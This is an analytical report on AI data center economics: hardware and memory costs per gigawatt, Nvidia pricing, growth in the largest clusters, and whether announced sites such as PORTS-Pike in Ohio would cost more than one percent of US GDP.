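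Efficiency improved at about its usual rate between the GB200 and Rubin, but higher prices slowed the growth in speed per dollar. According to SemiAnalysis, a Rubin GPU is about 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 GPU in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Both racks hold 72 GPUs, and the Rubin rack uses 1.66 times as much power, so speed per watt rose by a factor of 2.1 in two years, or 45 percent a year. At Morgan Stanley's price, speed per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.5, or 24 percent a year, about half the trend.

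In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU is only about 1.6 times as fast as its predecessor, so the new rack delivers slightly less speed per watt than the old one and 30 percent less speed per dollar. Cost per watt still rises by 38 percent, because it doesn't depend on speed.

Tests with a running language model suggest a smaller rise in cost per megawatt. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) ran DeepSeek R1 on engineering samples of a Vera Rubin rack and measured 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack and 5 times the performance per dollar. Dividing 5.4 by 5 gives an 8 percent rise in cost per megawatt. Their analysis uses total cost of ownership, which normally includes electricity and the building as well as the purchase price. Electricity and building costs change little from one generation to the next, so the cost of the hardware alone probably rose by more than 8 percent.

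### Memory, margins and custom chips

Memory explains most of the increase. Morgan Stanley estimates that the memory in a Vera Rubin rack costs about $2 million, 435 percent more than in a GB300 rack, which implies about $0.4 million for the older rack. The Vera Rubin rack holds 54 terabytes of memory for its CPUs, compared with 17 in a GB200 rack. It also holds at least $1 million of flash storage, while the GB200 rack had almost none. Without these items, the hardware costs about $21 per watt in both generations by Morgan Stanley's figures, so the earlier flat trend continued outside memory.

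Bernstein's higher price also comes from memory, specifically the high-bandwidth memory beside each GPU. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein expects this memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and that its model would roughly match Morgan Stanley's rack price if the memory cost $16.60 per gigabyte. A rack holds about 20.7 terabytes, so the higher memory price adds $0.75 million. The rack price rises by $1.3 million, which suggests that Nvidia's markup or other components account for the rest. The choice of memory price changes the cost of a gigawatt of IT power by about $5.5 billion.

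*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that memory makers received only 3 to 4 percent of the capital cost of a Blackwell site. Bernstein's figure of $3.2 million for memory and storage in each Rubin rack comes to $11.4 billion per gigawatt of facility power, about a quarter of Foxconn's total. The gap is too large to be explained by the fact that the first figure measures what the makers earn and the second measures what the buyer pays.

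Nvidia does not seem to expect this cost to disappear soon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements. About $203 billion is due in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 and $92 billion in the year after. However, the contracts may secure volume more than they fix prices, and memory bought at a high price could become a burden to Nvidia if the market weakened.

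Nvidia's margin is high enough to allow a large price cut, but the company plans to raise prices. It has absorbed some of the higher component costs to honor existing orders, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. New prices in the next fiscal year should bring the margin back to between 72 and 73 percent. If production costs don't change, raising the margin by one point would require a price increase of less than 4 percent. On the earnings call in November 2026, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against customers' own chips. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, largely avoided the question.

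Those rival chips include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much computing speed as a dollar spent on an H100. The ratio was 4.4 for Trainium2 and 5.9 for one type of TPU. Epoch prices the custom chips at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners. This raises their ratios, because an outside buyer would also pay the designer a margin.

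Custom chips also tend to do less computing per watt, and chips with high price-performance but low efficiency make a gigawatt cheaper. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI*, Morgan Stanley found that a gigawatt of Blackwell chips costs twice as much as a gigawatt of TPUs, and that Blackwell does up to eight times as much computing per watt as custom chips. The factor of two is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Half of $50 billion is $25 billion, which would leave only $10 billion for computers after $15 billion for the building. Bernstein's estimate of a 19 percent saving, approximately, on the whole site is easier to believe.

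Supply of these chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped through Broadcom, Google's partner, in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips have the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, double that of the previous quarter's shipments. Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell TPUs to other companies, so companies besides Google and Amazon could now fill a threshold cluster with custom chips.

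### Three cases for 2028 and 2030

All three cases start from a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt of IT power at the end of 2026, in current dollars and excluding a power plant.

In the falling case, the cost per gigawatt drops by 8.5 percent a year to $35 billion at the end of 2030, about what Bernstein's figures imply for custom chips today. Construction stays at $15 billion, so hardware has to fall from $35 billion to $20 billion. Halving the cost of memory outside the GPUs would save about $4 billion. Saving the other $11 billion would mean cutting the remaining hardware cost by about 35 percent, which would lower Nvidia's gross margin from 72 percent to about 57 percent if production costs didn't change. Alternatively, the owner could avoid most of that margin by using custom chips.

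The flat case follows the long trend. Hardware cost per watt falls by 3.4 percent a year, construction costs rise by 3.5 percent, and the total in 2030 is $48 billion, roughly unchanged from $50 billion. Memory prices stay high but stop rising, Nvidia keeps its present margin, and custom chips gain only a little share at the largest sites.

In the rising case, memory remains scarce and Nvidia passes the cost on. Hardware cost per watt grows by 10 percent a year, about half its recent pace, and construction costs grow by 5 percent. A gigawatt then costs $59 billion in 2028 and $69 billion in 2030.

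The last column of the table uses one percent of each year's GDP instead of the fixed threshold. If GDP grows 5 percent a year, that is $355 billion in 2028 and $391 billion in 2030.

| Case | Year | Cost per GW of IT power | GW for $322bn | GW for 1% of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 2028 | $42bn | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Falling | 2030 | $35bn | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Flat | 2028 | $50bn | 6.4 | 7.1 |
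| Flat | 2030 | $50bn | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Rising | 2028 | $59bn | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Rising | 2030 | $69bn | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The flat case has the best support, because six years of data fit it and the recent increase comes mostly from one component. For 2028, the rising case is nearly as plausible, given Nvidia's planned price increase and memory contracts. The falling case is more likely for 2030 than for 2028, because memory makers will have had time to add capacity and buyers will have had time to change suppliers.

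Prices for individual racks will be weak evidence of which case is coming true. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* repeats an estimate of unclear origin that puts the next version of the Rubin rack at 2.3 to 2.7 times the price of the current one. If the new rack also takes 2.3 to 2.7 times the power, or about 650 to 760 kilowatts of the site's capacity, the cost of a gigawatt will not change.

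### How much computing the threshold buys

The 6.4-gigawatt threshold cluster would contain 3.3 million GB300 GPUs. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster would equal about 8 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a cumulative world total of 15 million at its release, and the cluster would equal more than half of that.

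The same gigawatts can power about 2 million GPUs in Vera Rubin racks. Each GPU counts as 4 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic and almost 9 in 8-bit, so the cluster's capacity is 8 million H100-equivalents in 16-bit, no better than with the older racks, or 17 million in 8-bit. The larger figure is more relevant to companies that run their models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, as Nvidia's design encourages.

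A cluster of custom chips would provide similar total computing power but need more electricity. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents with 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that number per gigawatt, and at $35 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $322 billion would buy 6 to 7 million H100-equivalents.

The 2030 estimates multiply the gigawatts in each case by the computing capacity per gigawatt. Rubin provides about 2.7 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power in 8-bit arithmetic. Growth of 40 percent a year for four years would raise that to 10.3 million. Spending at the threshold would then buy about 66 million H100-equivalents in the flat case, 95 million in the falling case and 48 million in the rising case. If efficiency grew by 25 percent a year, the low end of what Pilz and colleagues found, the flat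 case would give 42 million. If 16-bit efficiency stayed at Rubin's level, the 16-bit figure would still be about 8 million in 2030.

### Would cheaper computing make such a cluster unnecessary?

A company that wanted no more than 17 million H100-equivalents could wait until 2030 and, in the flat case, pay about $84 billion instead of $322 billion. The investment site INDmoney likewise worries that Nvidia's new Rubin chip might reduce the company's sales if every data center can do its present work with fewer GPUs. Nvidia claims that Rubin can process ten times as much per watt when a finished model answers users.

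Software strengthens the argument because it lowers costs much faster than hardware does. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled current and past prices for running AI models on standard tests, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If even the slower rate lasted four years, the price would fall by a factor of 625, and supplying today's AI services to today's customers would not require a cluster costing one percent of GDP.

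However, demand for computing has grown as chips have improved. In the years that Pilz and colleagues studied, a dollar bought about 32 percent more computing each year, yet the hardware cost of the leading systems almost doubled annually. Epoch's sales data show the same pattern across the market. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, yet spending on chips rose 63 percent, from about $120 billion to $196 billion.

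One reason, according to Gundlach and colleagues, is that much of the progress on advanced tests was possible only with models that cost more to run, so developers competing to have the best model don't get the savings that users of last year's model do. Efficiency gains have not reduced purchases elsewhere either. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times in a year according to Epoch AI, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

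Rental prices are a more direct test, because a glut of computing should make old chips cheap to rent. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Kress's account of the market in November 2026. The price of tokens, the fragments of text AI services charge for, had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. Yet customers renewing leases on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, paid up to twice their original rate, and rents for one Blackwell chip had risen more than 60 percent since its introduction. Kress has an interest in presenting demand as strong, and scarce supply can also raise rents. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, told Observer that nobody knows how long the pricing power will last.

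None of this proves that low prices caused the extra spending. Models became more useful over the same years and investors became more willing to pay for data centers, so spending might have grown even if chips had not improved. Nvidia also financially backs some of its customers, so its sales are an imperfect measure of what buyers can afford on their own. Most of these figures are totals for the whole market, which could keep growing while owners spread the money over many medium-sized sites.

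Spending on chips rises whenever demand for computing grows faster than price-performance. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 150 percent a year since 2024, while price-performance has improved about 50 percent a year, so real spending has grown by roughly two-thirds a year. Cheaper computing would reduce total spending only if growth in demand slowed to less than 50 percent a year.

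## How large are clusters now, and when would the trend reach the threshold?

The largest AI cluster now running has about one gigawatt of IT power, about a sixth of the 6.4 gigawatts that one percent of US GDP would buy at the central estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. If the largest cluster's power kept growing as fast as it has since mid-2024, it would reach 6.4 gigawatts around the start of 2029. The sites that companies are building are too small to meet that date, which suggests 2030 or later.

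### The largest sites in November 2026

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, comes first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), follows with about 946 megawatts. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has about 824 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

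A new site of New Carlisle's size would cost about $52 billion at the central estimate, or 0.16 percent of GDP. Amazon probably paid less, because New Carlisle runs on the company's own Trainium chips. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the estimate for custom chips, the campus cost about $36 billion, or 0.11 percent of GDP. Colossus 2, the second-largest site by power, is probably the most expensive. It uses Nvidia chips, mostly of the Blackwell generation, for which the estimates run from $42 billion to $49 billion per gigawatt. At those rates it cost $40 billion to $46 billion, or up to 0.14 percent of GDP, which is about a seventh of the threshold.

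Total US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking has already passed one percent of GDP, but it is spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it reached 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

Meta, Google and Amazon each have a large site in or around New Albany, Ohio. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the three sites together should have had about 1.4 gigawatts by October, more than New Carlisle. They belong to competitors and do not form one network, so they count as three clusters here.

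### Estimating power from the outside

Owners seldom publish the IT power of a site, so Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images, permits and company statements. Modern AI data centers give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Researchers identify the type of equipment, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the heat that each unit can remove:

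IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit for the same building lists a water flow that corresponds to almost exactly that capacity.

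If the number and type of chips are known, a second method multiplies the chip count by the server power per chip and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more but rarely has the data for it. The air quality permits required for diesel backup generators provide a further check, because owners often size the generators to power the whole site. At the largest sites, though, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand.

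At Abilene, for example, six sources gave estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4, the usual ratio of facility power to IT power at a site not designed by a hyperscaler, gives 105 megawatts of IT power per building. The site's recorded IT capacity has risen from 105 megawatts to 211 and then 421 as more buildings opened.

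The true IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so nobody outside the companies can be sure that it is larger than Colossus 2. The New Carlisle estimate must also rely mainly on evidence other than cooling, because the cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

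These errors affect the ranking more than the date. A factor of 1.4 is half a doubling, or about five months of growth at the recent pace. An undiscovered larger site would matter more. The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, and most of its sites are in the United States. The researchers look for the largest sites first, so most of the sites they have missed are probably small, but they could have missed a larger one abroad.

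### How fast the record has grown

| Date | Largest site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| By November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the first six of these records. The record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.9 to 2.7. At that rate it doubled every 10 months, with an interval of 8 to 13 months.

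The trend is weak because it rests on only six points, and the growth between them was uneven. More than half of the total increase came in the nine months from June 2025 to March 2026, all of it at New Carlisle. In the more than seven months since then, the record has risen by only 14 percent, while growth at the trend rate would have been about two-thirds. The sizes and dates are also estimates. When the researchers varied them at random within their likely errors and refitted the line 10,000 times, the growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year.

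The record for computing capacity has grown faster than the record for power. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that it had grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Better chips explain the difference, because if power grows 2.3 times a year and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, computing capacity grows about 3.2 times a year.

The seven-month figure overstates the growth in cost, because each dollar buys more computing every year. Price-performance has improved by about 45 percent a year in current dollars, so the cost of the record-holder has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year (3.3 ÷ 1.45), which means it has also doubled roughly every 10 months. This is only a partial check on the power trend, since most of the computing figures are derived from estimates of power.

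Growth is slower over longer periods. Pilz and colleagues found that both the hardware cost and the power of leading systems doubled about every 13 months between 2019 and early 2025. Microsoft's Project Osmium, the earliest site in Epoch AI's table, had 48 megawatts at the start of 2021. New Carlisle's present size is 4.4 doublings above that, reached in 70 months, or one doubling every 16 months. Data from those early years is sparse, and if a larger site existed in 2021, growth since then was slower still. The 10-month doubling time may therefore reflect a temporary speedup that began when data centers funded after ChatGPT's release were completed.

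### Sites under construction to 2028

The clusters expected to set the next records are already under construction. The table estimates each cluster's cost at $50 billion per gigawatt, and its last column extends the trend line through the six past records to each completion date.

| Site | Expected completion | IT power (GW) | Cost ($bn) | Share of GDP | Trend at that date (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
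| Colossus 2, expanded | February 2027 | 1.53 | 77 | 0.24% | 1.7 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028 | 1.63 | 82 | 0.25% | 3.4 |
| New Carlisle, expanded | March 2028 | 1.93 | 96 | 0.30% | 4.1 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | May 2028 | 2.26 | 113 | 0.35% | 4.6 |

OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, with 1.75 gigawatts planned for 2028, is also among the largest. None of these sites would cost much more than a third of the threshold.

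Colossus 2 stays close to the trend, but the three sites due in 2028 have only about half the power it predicts. Epoch AI also fitted a line with one bend to all 11 past and projected records. The bent line scored better than a straight one on a standard statistical measure that penalizes extra complexity. Growth after the bend was 1.5 times a year, a doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it relies on five projections whose dates and sizes may change.

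The shortfall could also come from gaps in the list, which includes a planned site only after construction has begun. This explanation is more plausible for 2029 than for early 2028. A site would need 4.6 gigawatts to match the trend in May 2028. Construction usually takes about two years, so work would have begun by mid-2026, and a project that large would be hard to overlook. An owner could expand an existing campus faster, but probably not by more than two gigawatts.

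Schedules have moved in both directions. In Epoch AI's June 2026 table, New Carlisle's latest expansion was due that month, but by September the date was October 19. The first two phases of Goodnight, a site in Texas for Google DeepMind, slipped by six months over the same summer. Google's site in New Albany reached its next stage about four months early, and Abilene's latest expansion came roughly on time. The completion dates for Hyperion and New Carlisle did not change between June and September. Fairwater's may be less certain, since Microsoft paused construction of the second phase in January 2025.

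Growth in computing capacity should recover sooner than growth in power. In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that capacity would return to the seven-month trend around the turn of the year. Hyperion alone would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, several times as many as New Carlisle has today, on less than twice the power. If the newer chips also cost more per watt, as Rubin does, growth in spending on the largest site will slow less than growth in its power.

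### Dates for 6.4 gigawatts

The time to the threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed:

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold in GW ÷ present record in GW)

Growing from 1.037 to 6.4 gigawatts is a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings. If power doubles every 10 months, it reaches 6.4 gigawatts in January 2029, 26 months after November 2026. If it doubles every 13 months, that takes 34 months, until September 2029.

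A third rate comes from Fairwater, which grows from 1.037 to 2.263 gigawatts in the 18 months to May 2028, doubling about every 16 months. Continued growth at that rate would lead to 6.4 gigawatts in May 2030.

| Doubling time | Basis | 5.4 GW | 6.4 GW | 9.2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Fast end of the recent trend | mid-2028 | mid-2028 | late 2028 |
| 10 months | Recent trend | late 2028 | early 2029 | mid-2029 |
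| 13 months | Slow end of the recent trend; 2019–2025 | mid-2029 | late 2029 | early 2030 |
| 16 months | Growth to Fairwater in 2028 | early 2030 | mid-2030 | early 2031 |
| 20 months | Bend fitted to the 2028 sites | late 2030 | early 2031 | early 2032 |

The 5.4-gigawatt column uses the top of the cost range, $60 billion per gigawatt. The 9.2-gigawatt column uses $35 billion per gigawatt, for an owner such as Amazon or Google that fills the site with its own chips. That owner would need a much larger campus than the 6.4 gigawatts required at the central estimate of $50 billion. It would reach the threshold about 5 months later if the record doubled every 10 months, or about 10 months later if it doubled every 20. The growth rate has a greater effect, since changing the doubling time from 10 to 20 months delays a 6.4-gigawatt site by more than two years.

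The date also depends slightly on the starting point. New Carlisle is about a fifth smaller than the fitted line predicts for October 2026. The line reaches 6.4 gigawatts in October 2028, three months earlier than the date calculated from New Carlisle's actual size. The upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval reaches 6.4 gigawatts in February 2028, when the largest site known to be under construction will have about 1.6 gigawatts.

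Prices will change as the sites grow, which will affect the date. On the 16-month path, a site would reach the fixed threshold of $322 billion in May 2030 if costs stayed flat, around the end of 2029 if they rose to $69 billion per gigawatt by the end of 2030, and in early 2031 if they fell. If the threshold were instead one percent of GDP in the year of completion, a site on the same path with flat costs would reach it in the autumn of 2030.

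### Two earlier forecasts

Pilz and colleagues forecast a system with $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of facility power in June 2030, but the $200 billion excludes the building. They estimate that the building would cost about $10 billion per gigawatt, adding $90 billion for a total of $290 billion in 2025 dollars. At their growth rate, the total would pass the $322 billion threshold about two months later.

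Their total is $32 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $50 billion used here. Much of the difference arises because their figure is per gigawatt of facility power, while $50 billion is per gigawatt of IT power, equivalent to about $42 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The rest comes from older prices, since their hardware costs start from Colossus in March 2025, which had Nvidia's Hopper chips, and their construction cost comes from a 2023 source. At the central estimate, 9 gigawatts of facility power would cost about $375 billion, and their power trend would pass the threshold around March 2030.

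Their power forecast has been too low so far. It gave 600 megawatts of facility power for June 2026, when Colossus 2 had about 1.3 gigawatts, more than the forecast for June 2027. Fairwater, which is under construction, would need about 2.7 gigawatts in May 2028, and the forecast is 2 gigawatts for June 2028 and 5 gigawatts for June 2029. On that comparison, the industry's lead over the 2019–2025 trend would shrink from more than a year to about four months.

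Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected much faster growth. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he projected that the largest training cluster's power demand would grow tenfold every two years, from about 1 gigawatt around 2026 to about 10 gigawatts around 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. Its cost would rise from tens of billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and then to more than $1 trillion, over the same period.

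His projections for 2026 were very close. Colossus 2 has almost exactly the power he projected and slightly more than the million H100-equivalents. His 2028 projection of 10 gigawatts will almost certainly be too high by a factor of about four, because the largest site due by the middle of that year is Fairwater. A 10-gigawatt site would have to be well under construction now to be ready in 2028. His projection doubles every seven months, so even a short delay would leave builders well behind it.

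### Do larger sites take longer to build?

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that growth in computing will slow because larger projects have longer lead times, the time between deciding on a project and using it. A company can order a few thousand chips on short notice, but a site costing tens of billions of dollars takes years to plan and build. Investors may also want to see what one site earns before committing to a larger one. These delays would slow growth even if the money were available.

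Long lead times do not slow growth by themselves. If companies began a site twice as large every 10 months and each took three years to build, the record would still double every 10 months, three years behind the decisions. Growth slows only if each larger site takes longer than the one before:

doubling time of finished sites = doubling time of sites begun + extra building time per doubling

If the size of sites starting construction still doubled every 10 months, the 16-month doubling time up to Fairwater would require each doubling in size to add six months of building time. A 6.4-gigawatt site would then take about 16 months longer to build than a one-gigawatt site.

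A headline from Epoch AI (2025) put build times for the first gigawatt sites at "2 years or less", measured from the start of construction to the first evidence of gigawatt scale. Colossus 2 first appears in the data in February 2025 with no working capacity. It had 946 megawatts less than 16 months later and should have 1,531 after two years. Hyperion first appears in December 2024 and should open in January 2028, taking about three years to reach roughly the same power.

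A year's difference between two sites of similar size means that the builder and the location matter at least as much as scale. The two cases cannot show whether lead times grow with size, and Hyperion's date is still a projection. Satellite images also miss the months before construction starts, when owners buy land, arrange grid connections and negotiate loans. This stage may well take longer for larger sites, in which case construction times alone would understate how much lead times grow with size.

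There is better evidence that companies don't wait for one site's results before starting the next. Work on Colossus 2 began in the same month that Colossus 1 reached 278 megawatts. Meta started work on Hyperion about ten months before Prometheus, its large site in Ohio, had any power. Both companies committed to a second site before the first could have earned much. They may become more cautious when a single site costs $300 billion instead of $80 billion, but there is no sign of that in the tracked projects yet.

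Construction speed on a single campus is a more concrete obstacle to an early date. Colossus 2 grew from 239 to 946 megawatts in eight months, a rate of about 1.1 gigawatts a year. Microsoft plans to add 1.5 gigawatts at Fairwater in the 15 months to May 2028, or about 1.2 gigawatts a year. To reach 6.4 gigawatts there by January 2029, it would then have to add 4.1 gigawatts in eight months, five times its planned rate.

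On the 16-month path, Fairwater would have two years to add the same 4.1 gigawatts, or about 2.1 gigawatts a year. That is 1.7 times the planned rate, but it seems possible because builders can work on more halls at once and the fastest rate has been rising. At the planned 1.2 gigawatts a year, Fairwater would not reach 6.4 gigawatts until the autumn of 2031, so even the mid-2030 date depends on construction on a single campus speeding up considerably.

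No site now under construction has a planned size near 6.4 gigawatts. A cluster that reached the threshold in 2030 would have to be a large expansion of one of these campuses or a project that a company has announced but not yet begun to build.

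## Which announced sites would pass the threshold?

Two announced sites would clearly cost more than $322 billion if their owners built them in full. PORTS-Pike, in southern Ohio, would have about 8 gigawatts of IT power, and the developers of a campus in Amarillo, Texas, propose 11 gigawatts of power supply. PORTS-Pike is the stronger candidate because OpenAI has leased all of it. If construction keeps to the published schedule, PORTS-Pike will pass the threshold in 2031 or 2032.

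### The largest proposals

*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), by Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, lists the seven largest AI campuses that developers had proposed by January 2026. The table adds PORTS-Pike, which SoftBank presented two months later, and uses a newer figure for Meta's Hyperion. The last column applies the central estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt of IT power and leaves out power plants. A dash means the list has no entry.

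| Site | Developer | Tenant or user | Announced size (GW) | Leased or under construction | Phases | Stated cost | Cost at $50bn per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy (SoftBank) | OpenAI | 8 of IT power | 8 GW leased; construction due to begin in 2026 | 2028–2032 | $500bn, not itemized | $400bn |
| Amarillo, Texas | Fermi America, Texas Tech University System | – | 11 | – | – | – | $458–550bn |
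| Wonder Valley, Alberta | O'Leary Ventures, Greenview Industrial Gateway | – | 7.5 | – | – | – | $313–375bn |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta, Blue Owl | Meta | 5 | 1.63 GW under construction | 1.63 GW by January 2028; rest undated | more than $50bn | $208–250bn |
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | G42 and partners | OpenAI | 5 | – | – | – | $208–250bn |
| Data City, Laredo, Texas | Energy Abundance Development Corporation | – | 5 | – | – | – | $208–250bn |
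| GW Ranch, Pecos County, Texas | Pacifico Energy | – | 5 | – | – | – | $208–250bn |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | Homer City Redevelopment, Kiewit, GE Vernova | – | 4.5 | – | – | – | $188–225bn |

Most rows give a range because only PORTS-Pike's owners specify IT power. The lower cost in each range is based on the announced size divided by 1.2, in case that size is facility power, and the higher cost is based on the full size, in case it is IT power. The lower cost is probably closer to the truth, because the seven sizes in Uptime Institute's list add up to 45 gigawatts, which the institute describes as on-site power supply.

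A 5-gigawatt site falls short of the threshold on either reading. To reach $322 billion, it would have to cost more than $64 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is above every converted estimate for current chips.

Wonder Valley is a borderline case. If its 7.5 gigawatts are facility power, the cluster would cost $313 billion, slightly below the threshold. But the campus would run on its own gas plants, which would add $27 billion at the Ohio price of $3.6 billion per gigawatt, for a total of $340 billion.

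### How PORTS-Pike went from 10 gigawatts to 8

SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, presented the Ohio project in March 2026 at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. He promised $500 billion for a single 10-gigawatt campus, according to Insurance Journal's *SoftBank’s Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026). The campus had no customer at the time. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that had mainly developed solar and battery plants, would lead the work.

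On August 17, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power at the site for 20 years. The earlier figure of 10 gigawatts referred to generation, so the project has not shrunk. According to NVIDIA (2026), SoftBank and SB Energy will still build at least 10 gigawatts of generation, which is enough for 8 gigawatts of IT power. That ratio of 1.25 is close to the 1.2 used in this report's conversions.

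OpenAI (2026) puts its own agreement at about 8 gigawatts. Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report on SB Energy's draft papers for a stock market listing, adds that OpenAI signed 17 separate leases. Nvidia has promised to cover some of the landlord's losses on 4.25 gigawatts if OpenAI stops paying, and it has an option to back the other 3.75. Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* describes a site of 4.25 gigawatts that may later gain another 3.75, which makes it sound as if OpenAI had committed to only half of the campus.

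The part of PORTS-Pike that Nvidia backs is too small to reach the threshold. At $44 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, its 4.25 gigawatts cost $187 billion to $255 billion, while the full 8 gigawatts cost $352 billion to $480 billion. The campus therefore becomes a one-percent cluster only if SB Energy builds well into the other half, which has a tenant but no guarantee from Nvidia.

The campus's progress can conveniently be measured in buildings. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that the 4.25 gigawatts occupy nine buildings, and Pike County (2026) expects up to 17 in all, according to its summary of terms for a deal with SB Energy. Both figures work out to about 0.47 gigawatts per building, or half the power of Colossus 2. Each building would cost about $23.5 billion once filled with chips, so the fourteenth would take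 the campus past $322 billion.

The buildings will stand close enough together to count as one cluster. The old plant's 3,700 acres would make a square less than 4 kilometers across, and the private land SB Energy is also using borders the plant.

### What is settled and what is not

At the end of November 2026, SB Energy and Pike County still had no final agreement on taxes and local payments. Tackett (2026), in *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*, quotes the county's lawyer telling residents that "nothing has been decided". The draft terms also allow for a smaller campus. The county's figure of $1.5 billion in payments in place of property tax is based on 17 buildings. Apart from $120 million due early, however, SB Energy would pay only for buildings in operation.

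OpenAI's signed lease on 8 gigawatts is strong evidence that it wants the capacity. But it will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, so the lease doesn't oblige it to pay for buildings that SB Energy never finishes. OpenAI also acknowledges that development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

It is also unclear how much work has begun. WVXU's *Sen. Moreno* (2026) describes the March ceremony as a groundbreaking, but the county's November document lists construction as expected to start in 2026. In August, according to Hindustan Times, SB Energy had no data centers in operation, had 800 megawatts under construction company-wide, and had not yet built the Ohio campus. The first Ohio phase is also about 800 megawatts, but some or all of the capacity under construction may be at SB Energy's other sites.

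In filings and permitting records, the first buildings are much further along than the rest. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that SB Energy filed a signed Nvidia guarantee for Building 1 on November 19. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* found two data center buildings in the federal permitting record for the private land, about what 800 megawatts would need.

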